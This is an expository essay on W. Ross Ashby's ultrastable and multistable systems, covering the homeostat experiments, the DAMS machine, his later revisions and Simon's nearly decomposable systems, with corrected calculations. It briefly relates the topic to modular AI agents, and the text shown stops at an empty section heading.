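# Ashby's multistable system and modular adaptation in AI agents

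## Before the multistable system: why one large adapting machine is too slow

A multistable system is an adaptive system made of many small parts. Each part changes its own settings by trial and error until its behaviour is stable, and the parts act on one another only some of the time. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proposed the design in *Design for a Brain* (1952), an early work in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. He wanted to explain how a brain with billions of nerve cells could adapt within a lifetime and keep what it had already learned. A composite agent, an AI agent made of several models, modules or agents that act together, raises a version of the same problem, because each part may adjust well to its own task while the whole goes wrong.

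Ashby designed the multistable system to fix a problem with his earlier, simpler design, the ultrastable system. An ultrastable system with four variables works, but Ashby estimated that one with a thousand would take far longer than the age of the universe to adapt.

### The problem of parts and wholes

The book's recurring example is a kitten and a fire. When it first meets a fire, the kitten may paw at it, stalk it, sniff at it or walk almost into it. The grown cat sits where the heat is moderate, moves closer when the fire burns low and jumps away from a falling coal. Something in its nervous system has changed for the better. Ashby wanted to explain that change mechanically, without appealing to purpose.

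"Better" has no meaning at the level of a single nerve cell. An engine driver's neurons must close the throttle at a red light and open it at a green one, but nothing in the life of a neuron corresponds to a signal, a train or an accident. The same local action can also be right in one situation and wrong in another. If the driver crosses to the other side of the cab, the bend of the elbow that used to close the throttle now opens it. Genes can't specify the correct action for each neuron in advance, because there are far too few of them. Ashby counted about 50,000 human genes against 10 billion neurons, and modern counts widen the gap. The genes must instead fix a few general rules by which the parts come to coordinate themselves.

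To make "better" measurable, Ashby defined adaptive behaviour as behaviour that keeps the essential variables within limits. An essential variable is a quantity that must stay in a certain range if the system is to survive, such as the glucose in the blood (roughly 0.06 to 0.18 per cent) or the temperature of the cat's skin. Adaptation then becomes a kind of stability, which a mathematician can work with. But stability also belongs to the whole. Two stable systems may become unstable when someone joins them, and two unstable ones may form a stable pair. One of Ashby's examples has three variables that change at these rates:

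dx₁/dt = −3x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃
dx₂/dt = −6x₁ − 5x₂ + 6x₃
dx₃/dt = −5x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₃

If any one or two of the three variables are held fixed, the rest return to equilibrium after a disturbance. When all three are free to move, the disturbance grows, because the determinant of the coefficients is +10 and a stable linear system of three variables needs a negative determinant. An engineer who tested only individual variables and pairs would therefore miss the instability.

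### Ultrastability

Ashby's first answer uses two kinds of quantity. Main variables change continually as the system behaves. Step-functions are settings that stay constant until some variable crosses a limit, then jump to a new value. For example, the resistance of an electrical fuse stays low until the current reaches a critical level, then becomes very high.

While the step-functions stay constant, the main variables follow exactly one path from each starting state. The complete set of these paths is the system's field. If the path from the present state stays inside the limits, the step-functions stay as they are. If the path reaches a limit, a step-function jumps, the field changes, and the main variables continue from their current state along a new path. This repeats until a field arises that keeps the main variables inside the limits, which is called the terminal field. A system that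 works this way is ultrastable.

A bad field causes the settings to change, which produces a new field, while a good one leaves them alone, so nothing in the process has to recognise a good field. Ashby likened this to natural selection. A terminal field can still be poor, for instance if it leaves the main variables circling just inside a limit, but small random disturbances tend to push such a system past the limit and restart the search.

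If an ordinary automatic pilot is connected to the ailerons the wrong way round, it will increase every roll until the aircraft is lost. An ultrastable automatic pilot, which has the extra layer, would also increase the roll at first, but once the roll crossed its limit, its settings would change until they brought the wings level. Di Paolo (2006), in a university lecture on Ashby's work, described the ultrastable system as stable against two sorts of disturbance: frequent small pushes to the main variables, which the existing field corrects, and occasional lasting changes in conditions, which require a new field.

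One large adapting machine has plenty of fields to try but too little time to try them. If each step-function can take two values, n of them give up to 2ⁿ combinations, so twenty provide more than a million. Ashby calculated that a person who used up ten fields a second, day and night for seventy years, would need only thirty-five such step-functions to avoid repeating a field.

### The homeostat

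Ashby completed a working ultrastable machine, the homeostat, in 1948. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and the angles of the four magnets are the main variables. Each unit sends the other three a current proportional to its magnet's deviation from the centre. Each incoming current passes through components that set its direction and strength, then through a coil that pushes the receiving magnet. With some settings of these components, the four magnets come to rest at the centre and resist displacement. With others, they swing outwards faster and faster.

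A stepping switch in each unit selects the settings. Each switch has 25 positions, whose values Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. Four switches give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves one position. The switch keeps stepping every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back.

In the simplest trial, a single unit fed its output back into itself. Ashby reversed the connection, the magnet moved to its limit, and the first new setting happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth restored stability. In a trial with two interacting units, he reversed the first unit's effect on the second by hand. The switch then reached a setting that reversed the second unit's effect on the first, which compensated for his change.

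In a more telling test, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication nobody had thought of when the machine was built. The homeostat became unstable, searched, and found settings that worked. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, because it had adapted to conditions that included the fibre.

### Where the simple machine fails

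In the eleventh chapter of the book, Ashby lists his machine's failings. He accepted some of them because he wanted to copy the living brain, faults included. If the limits that trigger a change of settings are set at the wrong values, the machine may stabilise around the wrong goal, or do nothing while an essential variable drifts towards a fatal value. He compares this to the case of a seven-year-old girl, insensitive to pain from birth, whose mother several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove.

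The machine also fails when changes are sudden. Suppose the homeostat controlled a relay which, at one particular state, released a powerful spring that dragged the magnets from the centre. The machine would run straight into that state because no deviation would come first as a warning. A stalking cat exploits the same weakness in its prey. The machine must also keep each setting long enough for it to work, but drop a bad one before it does damage.

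Ashby took these shared weaknesses as support for the model. They are weak support, because any learner that changes only after an error will fail in much the same ways, whatever its inner workings.

Ashby did not defend two further faults in this way. The first is that success in the homeostat is all or nothing. After three failed settings it was no nearer to stability than at the start, and after the fourth it was completely stable, whereas a puppy grows steadier on its legs day by day. The second is that the machine does not retain earlier adaptations. If it adapts to environment A, then to environment B, and is returned to A, it has to search again from the beginning, whereas a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two. This happens because the switch positions are the only record of the adaptation to A, and the search for B moves the switches. Williams (2006), in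 *Homeostatic Adaptive Networks*, a doctoral thesis that included a simulated homeostat, used the term "organisation death" for the general effect, in which the system no longer exists in its earlier form once a loss of stability has changed the settings.

The machine can avoid this forgetting if A and B alternate during the search. A setting that suits only one of them will fail at the next change, so the first setting to survive will suit both. Ashby demonstrated this on the homeostat by reversing one of its connections at intervals. But the search takes much longer as the number of environments grows. If each field has a one-in-ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and the average search for one environment takes a second, then the average search for N environments takes 10ᴺ/10 seconds. That is 100 seconds for three environments and 3.2 billion centuries for twenty.

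### Three waiting times

The same arithmetic applies when the environment stays the same and the machine grows. To show this, Ashby compared three ways N main variables might all become stable. He gave each variable an independent chance p of becoming stable in any second. In his example, N is 1,000 and p is one half.

| How stability comes about | Formula | Printed in 1952 | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
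| All variables in the same second | 1/pᴺ | 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries | 3.4 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | N/p | about 8 minutes | about 33 minutes |
| All independently | of the order of 1/p | about half a second | about 11 seconds for the last to settle |

The figure is right. All thousand variables have a one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of being favourable in the same second, so the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds.

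The other two printed values, eight minutes and half a second, are too small. When the variables settle in turn, each takes two seconds on average, so the total is 2,000 seconds. Eight minutes is about 500 seconds, which is what one gets by multiplying 1,000 by a half instead of dividing by it. The half-second looks like the same mistake, since the average wait for one variable is 1/p, or two seconds. But when all the variables settle at the same time, the total depends on the slowest of the thousand. About half of the unsettled variables settle each second, so roughly one is left after ten seconds, and the average wait for the last is a little over eleven seconds. Ashby did warn that this third time was hard to specify and that the estimates were rough.

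Neither correction changes the conclusion, because 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds is still more than 10²⁹⁷ times as long as 2,000 seconds. Doubling the number of variables adds only about one second in the independent case, while adding a single variable doubles the wait in the all-at-once case.

The calculation is less reliable for a real, fully connected machine. Whether one variable settles there depends on what the others are doing, so their chances are not independent and pᴺ is at best an approximation. Ashby knew this and tried a more direct test. He filled square tables with random whole numbers from −9 to 9, treated each table as the coefficients of a linear system, and checked whether the system was stable. By his own account the results proved little, though they suggested that a large system assembled at random will seldom be stable.

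The two faster arrangements save time because a variable that has settled stays settled while the rest keep searching. Ashby illustrated this with passing traffic. Suppose an observer wants to see cars whose number plates end in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. If ten consecutive cars must show the digits in order, the wait is about 10 billion cars. If the observer can wait for a 0, then for a 1, and so on, ignoring the cars in between, the book's figure is about fifty cars. (It should be a hundred, since each digit takes ten cars on average.) Crystals grow in the same way. The billions of molecules in a visible crystal would never all fall into place at once, but a single molecule can join a crystal that has already begun to form.

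### Iterated systems

The simplest machine that keeps its partial successes is a set of unconnected ultrastable systems, which Ashby called iterated systems. Each has its own few main variables, its own step-functions and its own part of the environment, and it reaches its terminal field without disturbing the others.

This removes both of the faults that Ashby could not defend. A set of a hundred such systems can be partly adapted, say forty or ninety per cent. A system that is still searching cannot undo another's adaptation, so the number of adapted systems cannot fall while conditions stay the same.

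Ashby found an example in a living animal in the zoologist George Parker's work on sea anemones. Parker fed an anemone from one side of its mouth, alternating bits of meat with bits of filter paper soaked in meat juice. For eight or ten trials the tentacles on that side took in both, but after that they accepted the meat and discarded the paper. When Parker moved to the opposite side of the mouth, the tentacles there also took both at first, then learned the difference. Well-controlled evidence of associative learning in sea anemones and their relatives is still sparse, so this experiment is a weak basis for conclusions about how the animal told meat from paper. Ashby's argument requires only that the change stayed on the side where it happened.

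The anemone also shows the drawback of iterated systems, since one half of the animal had to learn what the other half had already learned. The drawback is more serious for an animal with more to coordinate. During chewing, the tongue has to move out of the way as the teeth close, so the right position for the tongue depends on what the jaw is doing. If the system that moves the tongue had no connection with the one that moves the jaw, each could settle into a stable routine while the teeth bit the tongue. Iterated systems adapt quickly because they leave out the relations between parts, but in Ashby's original problem those relations determined whether an action was correct.

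A system with every part connected to every other is no better as a model of an animal. When a learner driver changes gear, the car veers towards the pavement, but with practice the driver can change gear without disturbing the steering. Part of learning to drive is making these two actions independent. The physiologist Charles Sherrington had already reported something similar in the spinal reflexes of dogs, where two reflexes may have no effect on each other when both are weak but interfere when either is strong. Such findings led Ashby to study systems between the two extremes, whose parts are connected at some times and separate at others.

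## 1952: how the multistable system adapts part by part

Two connected parts of a machine can act independently while the variables that link them stay constant. Ashby used this to design a system whose parts could adapt separately at one moment and act together at the next.

### Part-functions and the wall of constancies

A part-function is a variable that is constant for some periods and varies in others. Examples include the pressure on a car's brake pedal and the activity of an animal's sneezing mechanism. A variable with a threshold often behaves this way because it stays constant while the signal reaching it is below the threshold. Nerve cells have thresholds, so Ashby expected part-functions to be common in the brain.

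Ashby defined variable A as independent of variable C if A behaves identically from two starting states that differ only in the value of C. Suppose A and C can affect each other only through a third variable, B. A change in C can then reach A only while B varies. Ashby called a set of constant variables in B's position a wall of constancies. A surgeon can make the centres in an animal's spinal cord independent of its brain by cutting the cord, but freezing or anaesthetising a segment works too, because the segment only has to stop varying.

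The parts of a multistable system are loosely joined, however many connections they have, because the variables between them are often constant. Having few connections does not have the same effect. Two parts that share one freely varying variable are as thoroughly joined as two that share many. Each part responds to the shared variable's value, its rate of change, the rate at which that rate changes, and so on, so all the variables on one side can affect the other.

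The boundaries between the system's parts shift with the situation because different stimuli activate different sets of variables. Ashby called this dispersion, and it begins in the sense organs. Radiation with a wavelength of 0.5 thousandths of a millimetre excites the eye but not the skin, while radiation longer than 0.8 thousandths excites the skin but not the eye. Even slightly different stimuli can lead to very different activity deeper in the nervous system. Pavlov trained a dog to salivate when it heard a number 15 organ pipe but not a number 16, with everything else in the room the same.

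Whether a wall exists also depends on what the observer measures. If x changes and y doesn't, then x + y and x − y both change, so an observer who recorded only the sum and the difference would find nothing constant. Ashby recorded in his notebooks that the division of a whole by part-functions does not survive a change of coordinates, according to ashby.info's *Other Index 3*, which indexes his entries on the multistable system. The activity of particular cells is a natural thing to measure in a brain, but the book gives no proof that the walls would appear at that level.

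### Why fewer active variables make stability easier

Ashby measured the difficulty of stabilising a system by the proportion of its possible settings that leave it unstable. He then argued that a system of N part-functions, of which k are active on average, is as hard to stabilise as a system of k variables that never stop changing. At any moment the other N − k variables are constant, so their rows are all zeros in the table of coefficients that describes how small disturbances grow or shrink. Stability therefore depends on the k rows and columns of the active variables.

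In Ashby's earlier calculation, a thousand active variables, each with an even chance of settling, needed about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ trials. If only ten are active at a time, each set of ten needs about 2¹⁰, or roughly a thousand. This reduction depends on very few variables being active at once, and Ashby concluded in a notebook entry listed by ashby.info that the average number could hardly exceed six to ten.

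The proof has two limits. Ashby had to assume that part-functions, while active, behave statistically like variables that are always active. The proof also covers only one state of the system at a time. As the system moves, other sets of ten become active, and each must be stable too. Sets with separate settings can settle separately, but any setting that two sets share has to suit both, which brings back some of the old difficulty.

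Another entry in ashby.info's index credits the psychologist Karl Lashley with showing that most cells of the cortex must be active most of the time. If Lashley and Ashby meant the same thing by "active", k is close to N in the brain and the advantage mostly disappears. But they may have meant different things, because Ashby replaced rapid oscillations by their average, so a cell that fires at a steady rate would count as constant.

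### The 1952 definition

A multistable system, in the 1952 book, is a set of many ultrastable systems whose main variables act on one another and are all part-functions. Each part's step-functions change only when that part's own main variables reach a critical state, and they act directly only on that part. Parts influence one another through their main variables alone. (The later version in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Multistable System* starts instead from an environment whose subsystems have many states of equilibrium.)

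The multistable system as a whole is still ultrastable, but a failure changes settings only in the parts where a variable has crossed a limit. Less of the system therefore has to search at a time than in a fully connected machine, where any failure can disturb settings everywhere.

When a kitten burns its paw, the settings that moved the paw should change and the settings for chewing should not. The 1952 definition of the multistable system does this by giving every part its own limits, but it doesn't explain how a burn, which is bad for the whole kitten, registers in the part that caused it. Ashby noted in a later review of the definition, listed by ashby.info, that it assumed "discriminating" feedback, meaning feedback that reaches the right settings.

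Ashby used this definition to state when an old adaptation survives a new one. Suppose an animal adapts to environment α, then to β, and then returns to α. Its responses to α will be unchanged if and only if a wall of constancies separates the variables active in those responses from the step-functions that changed during the adaptation to β. In iterated systems, the unconnected sets described earlier, this wall is permanent. Part-functions can form a temporary wall, so the same variables can still interact at other times.

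An earlier adaptation can change somewhat and still meet the animal's needs. A driver who learns to handle a second car, for example, may afterwards drive the first one a little differently but just as safely.

### Does the brain have to be multistable?

Ashby wanted to show that the brain must work roughly like this. He began from four assumptions:

1. The nervous system adapts by ultrastability.
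2. It can keep one adaptation while it acquires another.
3. It does not manage this by dividing into permanently separate parts.
4. It has no special mechanisms for special environments, so its variables should, if possible, be statistically alike.

Some step-functions change during the second adaptation. The variables involved in the first adaptation behave as before, by the second assumption, so they must be independent of those step-functions and of any main variables that the step-functions affect. This independence requires a wall of constancies, which is temporary by the third assumption. Some main variables must therefore be part-functions, and some step-functions must have only local effects. These variables are typical by the fourth assumption, so part-functions and local step-functions must be common throughout the system.

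The argument has a gap at the second assumption, because an adaptation can persist without independence if one setting happens to suit both environments. The homeostat reached such settings under alternating conditions, but the gap is small because they are too rare to account for an animal with thousands of habits.

Ashby also concludes too quickly that parts can be independent only if the variables between them stay constant. His own mathematical appendix gives the example of a jammed radio broadcast, in which a violently fluctuating jamming signal can make the listener independent of the broadcaster. He restores the need for constancy by requiring that the isolated part's behaviour depend only on its own state. An animal's habit does not have to meet that requirement to keep working. If the habit tolerates some outside disturbance, it could keep working even while the variables separating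 it from other parts fluctuate.

The conclusion depends mostly on the fourth assumption. Without it, Ashby has shown only that some temporary walls exist, not that the whole brain is built around them. He treated the variables as alike on the grounds that there are too few genes to specify every connection. But a small number of genes can specify several kinds of tissue, and Ashby accepted that some functions, such as receiving signals from the retina, have a fixed place in the cortex.

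The argument also does not establish that each part has its own limits. Old settings could survive because they have become fixed, a possibility Ashby uses later in the book. The argument shows only that a brain that stores many adaptations in shared tissue needs some way to keep them from affecting one another, and temporary constancy is a plausible way. Ashby (1956) recorded what he considered a better proof in *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, and summed up its conclusion as the "separation of learning parts".

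### Three units on the homeostat

Ashby used three units of the homeostat to show one part adapting to two others that it interacts with at different times. Unit 1 exchanged signals with units 2 and 3, which had no direct connection to each other. He turned units 2 and 3 into part-functions by placing bars in the machine so that their magnets could move only downwards from the centre. When magnet 1 was above the centre, unit 1 interacted with unit 2 while unit 3 stayed still. When it was below, units 2 and 3 swapped roles.

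Ashby fixed the effects of unit 1 on the others, so that an upward movement of magnet 1 pushed magnet 2 down and a downward movement pushed magnet 3 down. The stepping switch in unit 1 controlled both return effects. The run went as follows:

| Switch setting | Units 1 and 2 | Units 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Unstable | Not reported |
| After one change | Stable | Unstable |
| After two changes | Unstable | Stable |
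| After three changes | Unstable | Not reported |
| After four changes | Stable | Stable |

The switch stopped at the fifth setting, and unit 1 then remained stable through repeated interactions with either neighbour. Given the directions of the fixed effects, a downward movement of magnet 2 had to pull magnet 1 down, and a downward movement of magnet 3 had to push magnet 1 up. If the directions are random, about one setting in four meets both conditions, so a short search was likely.

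Ashby pointed out that the same principle applied in his earlier trial with alternating conditions, so it has the same drawback. By the third setting, the switch had already lost the stable connection with unit 2 that it found at the second, so the run demonstrates coordination, not retention of an earlier adaptation. With two neighbours, one setting in four works, but with twenty it would be about one in a million. A large multistable system can avoid this problem only if most of its parts share settings with very few others.

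### Why small adaptations come first

Division into parts makes fast adaptation possible, but Ashby also had to explain why a system would adapt that way when slower ways were open to it. His answer came from chemistry. Ferrous chloride, potassium chlorate and hydrochloric acid could in principle react through a single collision of thirteen molecules, but they react through a series of steps, the slowest of which needs only three molecules. The stepwise reaction is faster, so it uses up the material before the slower one can start.

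Ashby applied this to an environment of eight variables that can become stable either as two independent groups of four or as a single group of eight. If each variable has an even chance of settling on each trial, all eight settle together about once in 256 trials, while a particular group of four settles about once in 16. A group that has settled keeps its field, so only the other four variables have to go on searching. Two groups that settle one after the other therefore need about 32 trials in total.

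An environment made of independent parts will therefore tend to produce a set of independent reactions. Ashby said this happens because it must, not because it is the best arrangement. The reasoning also depends on the environment. If the groups of four disturb each other, the one that settled first may not stay settled. If all eight variables have to be right together, the system has no faster way to settle.

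The parts of a multistable system change as it runs, because different disturbances activate different combinations of variables. Variables that act as one part now may belong to several parts a moment later. Ashby warned that his talk of one subsystem adapting to another was only a convenient form of words.

### Building one adaptation on another

Many environments can be mastered only by learning things in a certain order. A puppy has to learn to run before it can learn to catch rabbits. Ashby cites experiments by Wolfe and Cowles, who taught chimpanzees to exchange tokens for fruit. The chimpanzees could then learn to open problem boxes that contained tokens, but only if they had learned the exchange well.

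Ashby imagined a young animal that has learned to move around without hitting things. Its "avoiding" system includes its eyes, muscles, skin, part of its brain and the objects around it, and it keeps the pressure on the skin within limits. The animal must now learn to find its own food. Its "feeding" system includes the food supply and part of the brain, and it must keep blood glucose within limits. The two systems interact whenever the search for food takes the animal near an obstacle, as when a dog chases a rabbit through a wood.

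Ashby assumed that the settings of the avoiding system can no longer change. The avoiding system is then part of the feeding system's environment, much as the glass fibre between the magnets was part of the homeostat's. The feeding system goes on changing its own settings until its behaviour keeps blood glucose within limits while the avoiding system acts as usual. The animal then gets food without collisions, although avoiding collisions was never a goal of any part of the feeding system. If the feeding system's settings also become fixed, the animal can add a third skill in the same way.

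The weak point is the assumption that old settings become fixed. Ashby's evidence was an experiment by the psychologist C. P. Duncan, who gave rats electric shocks to the brain at various times after they had run through a maze. Shocks within about half an hour seemed to wipe out the memory, while later ones did not. This shows that a memory can become resistant to electric shock, but not that it becomes resistant to new learning, which the feeding system requires. Fixed settings also have a drawback, since all later learning has to work around any fault in the avoiding system.

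### When good habits combine badly

Once old settings can change, the theory's main difficulty is that the trial and error for each new habit may change settings on which old habits depend. Ashby supposed, as the simplest hypothesis, that activity spreads through the brain's association areas at random. He compared the result to a town in which some chimneys smoke in a west wind and others in a north wind. Local details decide which chimneys smoke, but on a map the two groups are mixed together. Random spread fitted the finding that damage to most parts of the cortex weakens many habits slightly and destroys none in particular. But it also means that unrelated habits may use the same variables, so learning one may disrupt another.

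New learning can make people forget what they learned earlier. In 1900 the psychologists Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker tested people half an hour after a lesson. Those who had been idle since the lesson recalled 56 per cent of it, while those who had gone on to learn something new recalled 26 per cent. Later experiments found that interference was greatest when the new material resembled the old, as when people learned two sets of four-figure numbers. Ashby expected this, since similar stimuli are more likely to activate the same variables. The results would also fit any other theory in which similar memories share storage.

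Two intact habits can also conflict. A kitten has learned to go right up to the warmth of its mother when cold, and right up to the redness of meat when hungry. One day, cold and hungry, it sees a fire, and both habits lead it to approach.

Part of Ashby's answer was habituation, the decline of a response to a repeated stimulus. If one part keeps pushing another past its limits, the second part's settings change until the push no longer has that effect. In a trial with two homeostat units, he repeatedly moved the first magnet by the same amount. The second unit's switch changed four times, then stayed at a setting where its magnet barely moved. Parts should therefore come to disturb each other less. But Ashby admitted that the process tends to remove interactions altogether, which doesn't help when a task requires parts to work together. In a 1957 notebook entry, he wrote that habituation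 is not necessary and that the opposite may occur.

Ashby relied on renewed trial and error to correct harmful combinations. The kitten burns itself, and its settings change until it responds to the fire safely. But this process doesn't protect the original habits. A kitten that has stopped approaching warm things may also stop approaching its mother, and would then have to search again for settings that suit both the fire and its mother.

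By 1956 Ashby doubted that such repairs would always accumulate. He wrote in his journal that a system correcting many parts will settle with a certain percentage of them adapted, and will drift back if it rises above that level. Suppose a system has a hundred parts, and each repair has a two per cent chance of upsetting each part that already works. Once fifty parts work, each repair upsets one of them on average, so the number of working parts stops rising. The following year he concluded that random dispersion would not divide a problem into separate parts to any useful degree.

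In the 1952 book, Ashby compared trial and error with natural selection to argue that trial and error would be enough. Evolution has coordinated the spinal reflexes and the body's chemistry, although each new reflex could upset the old ones. A bird that evolved a reflex for pecking at a round white fungus might start pecking its own eggs. Natural selection removes organisms with harmful combinations and replaces them with randomly different ones. Ultrastability likewise replaces harmful settings with randomly different ones. It also gets many opportunities to do so. An adult who can put the cap on a pen without damaging the nib has practised similar movements countless times, with buttons, keys, needles and shoelaces.

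The comparison leaves out an advantage of evolution. When a new reflex kills one bird, thousands of others still have the old one, but a brain that overwrites a good setting may have no other copy. Ashby's rule is to change the settings *responsible* for the harm, which assumes discriminating feedback, as his definition did. Ashby conceded that mathematicians had hardly begun to study such systems and that he could give no rigorous proof. He concluded only that it was "not impossible" for ultrastability to account fully for adaptive behaviour as complex as a human being's.

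## After 1952: Ashby's revisions and the mathematics of partly connected systems

Ashby could not prove that a multistable system would adapt, but he tried to build one. He began planning it around 1950 and called it DAMS, for Dispersive and Multistable System.

### DAMS

*Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (Malapi-Nelson, 2015), a thesis on the history of cybernetics, traces the DAMS project through Ashby's diary. Ashby wanted a machine complicated enough to surprise its designer and able to keep one adaptation while it searched for the next. The homeostat's wires always conduct, so a change anywhere affects all four units. DAMS had neon tubes, which conduct only above a threshold, so an unlit tube could isolate a part that had already adapted.

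Ashby could not find a design he trusted, because the possible circuits became too complicated for him to work out how they would behave. He then decided that his theory made a design unnecessary. If a multistable system organises itself, its wiring should not matter much, so he resolved to "throw the design to the winds, join all at random, and trust". By the time the machine had ten valves, he could hardly understand what it was doing.

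Malapi-Nelson reports that Ashby watched DAMS for two years and that it never became stable. But the entries for his notes on the machine in ashby.info's *Other Index 4* mention habituation, states in which DAMS could come to rest, and a kind of stability in the number of neons lit, though some of these may be calculations rather than observations. Ashby concluded that DAMS was too small to show multistability. He neglected it from March 1953 to August 1956, and a later entry reads "DAMS was built by an ignoramus". Malapi-Nelson, citing Andrew Pickering's history *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), adds that the 1952 book reported the machine in a footnote that later editions omitted.

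Ashby estimated that DAMS was too small to test the multistable design, so its results are poor evidence against that design. They are better evidence against the idea that random wiring would be enough. In his notes for a second version, Ashby wrote that it must concentrate on selection, according to ashby.info's *Other Index 4½*.

### Sending corrections to the right part

Ashby also began to doubt the theory early. Ashby (1952), in *Volume 16 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, recorded the book's first advertisement on page 4123. By page 4240 he thought that the multistable system "probably keeps melting down its adaptations", and by page 4263 that it was not general enough because it had no levels. These are one-line summaries from ashby.info, which give his conclusions but not his arguments. "Levels" may refer to skills built on other skills, since the 1952 definition gives every part the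 same status.

In 1956 Ashby reached the estimate described earlier, that the share of adapted parts levels off because each repair may upset parts that already work. He concluded that a system can accumulate adaptations successfully only if corrective feedback goes fairly accurately to the settings at fault. In the earlier example, the number of working parts stalled at about fifty out of a hundred. If more accurate feedback cuts the chance that a repair upsets any given working part from 2% to 0.2%, each repair upsets at most 0.2 working parts on average, and the number can climb to a hundred.

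Keeping habits physically apart would also protect them, but Ashby found this too wasteful. Because the habits would be placed at random, r habits would need about r² places, so a thousand habits would need a million. There are about r²/2 pairs of habits, and with r² places each pair has a one in r² chance of landing in the same place, so the expected number of clashes is still about a half.

He thought the feedback should spread as widely as the errors do, starting broad and then narrowing. But it can be selective only if some channel carries the necessary information. The methods he knew of in 1957 sent corrections only to parts that showed a sign of current or recent activity. He noted that other people were already building machines with selective feedback, including Marvin Minsky's SNARC, an early learning machine. A sign of activity narrows the search for the parts that need correcting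 but isn't enough to identify them. When the kitten burns its paw, the parts that detected the fire, moved the legs and kept the balance were all active, and most of them worked correctly.

Ashby also changed his mind about how to divide the system. His "fundamental rule" was that if a major good comes from accumulating minor goods, each minor good should have its own ultrastable system. For example, keeping warm and keeping fed could each have one. The rule works when each minor good is good whatever happens to the others, but it doesn't settle the case of the tongue and the teeth, where the right position for one depends on the other.

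By 1960 Ashby accepted that adaptation needs additional machinery, which he called "ancillary regulations" and attributed to natural selection. Malapi-Nelson sees this as a return to design, after Ashby had tried to do without it. That reading fits his attempt to wire DAMS at random, but Ashby had always allowed the genes to supply a few general rules. A rule for directing feedback could be one of them, provided that it does not have to specify the correct response to each hazard, such as a fire or a falling coal.

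### The 1960 definition

The second edition of *Design for a Brain* describes the environment as well as the organism. As Principia Cybernetica Web reproduces it, the new definition makes four assumptions:

1. The environment consists of many subsystems, each with many states of equilibrium.
2. These subsystems interact weakly, either because they have few connections or because they are often at equilibrium.
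3. The organism adapts by ultrastability. Its feedback rejects every equilibrium that leaves an essential variable outside its limits.
4. The reacting part of the organism consists of subsystems with no direct connections between them. Each has its own essential variables and its own feedback to its settings.

In the 1952 version, the parts acted directly on one another through their main variables. In the 1960 version, the organism's parts affect one another through the environment. For example, if the part that pursues food moves a dog towards a tree, the part that avoids obstacles responds to the tree, so the two parts need no direct connection.

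The new definition also assigns particular essential variables to each part, so harm can be traced to a specific part, which the 1952 version did not allow. This helps only if those variables depend mainly on that part's behavior. If the temperature of the paw depends equally on ten parts, assigning it to one of them will often mean correcting the wrong part.

To coordinate, a part must still find settings that suit all its neighbours, as in the three-unit trial on the homeostat, and each additional neighbour lengthens the search.

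Ashby limited the design to loosely joined environments. His chapter *Adaptation in the multistable system*, reissued in 2008, distinguishes richly joined environments, where communication between subsystems is close to the maximum, from those where there is little, and briefly dismisses the richly joined kind. An animal can't adapt to a richly joined environment one part at a time, because its solution to one part will not hold while the others change.

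### Multistable and polystable

The environment in this definition is polystable. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Polystable System*, which draws on the 1960 edition, describes a polystable system as one whose parts have a high proportion of equilibrium states and temporarily become independent of one another. Its connections may be many or few, and between those extremes small stable groups form and break up. The number of stable variables rises and falls until all the groups happen to be stable at once, and the system then stops changing.

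A polystable system has many equilibria, but it need not have essential variables or any way to reject bad equilibria. A multistable system also has feedback that selects among its equilibria, part by part. A panel of light switches is an extreme case of polystability because its parts never interact. Each switch stays up or down until someone moves it, so twenty switches have more than a million resting states, and the panel stays in a dark arrangement as readily as in a well-lit one. If each room also had a sensor that flipped its switches at random until the light was adequate, the whole system would be multistable.

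The high proportion of equilibria is necessary because a whole is at rest only when every part is. Ashby worked out in 1957 that if the parts are fully general and independently specified, the chance that a given state is an equilibrium of the whole is the product of the chances for the parts. With a hundred parts, the chance is about 8 in 10³¹ if each part is at rest in half of its states, and 37 per cent if each is at rest in 99 per cent of them. Parts at rest also pass on no changes, so a high proportion of equilibria temporarily divides the whole into separate subsystems, as the wall of constancies did.

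A part's many equilibria can also replace step-functions. Ashby had written in 1952 that adaptation could instead use "basins", the sets of starting states that lead to the same equilibrium. A part can then store an adaptation in the equilibrium it has reached, without a separate switch.

Ashby did not distinguish "multistable" from "polystable" until page 5800 of his notebooks. According to the index on ashby.info, much of what he had filed under "multistable" before then probably concerns polystable systems. The remark about melting adaptations may be an example.

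### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

In 1962 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave another account of loosely connected systems in "The Architecture of Complexity". The notes *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* list him among those Ashby influenced. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the links within its parts are strong and the links between them are weak but not negligible. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run and responds to the others only in an aggregate way in the long run. His example was a building in which the air within each room soon reaches an even temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer.

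Simon argued that complex things arise faster from stable parts, and compared two watchmakers who each build watches from 1,000 pieces. The first must start again from nothing if interrupted. The second builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. Simon estimated that if the chance of interruption is one per cent at each piece, the first watchmaker would take about 4,000 times as long. A direct calculation gives about 2,000 times, since the first needs 2.3 million placements and the second 1,170. Ashby illustrated the same saving with number plates and crystals.

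Simon's weak links act all the time, whereas Ashby's parts may affect one another strongly at one moment and not at all at the next. The difference matters because weak effects can add up. Suppose each part returns to equilibrium at a rate of 1 when alone, but also pushes every other part in the direction of its own deviation with a strength of 0.01. The combined deviation then changes at a rate of −1 + 0.01(n − 1), where n is the number of parts. A system of 50 parts is stable, but a system of 102 is not, although no single link is stronger. If the pushes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the limit would be about 10,000 parts.

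### How many links a random network can bear

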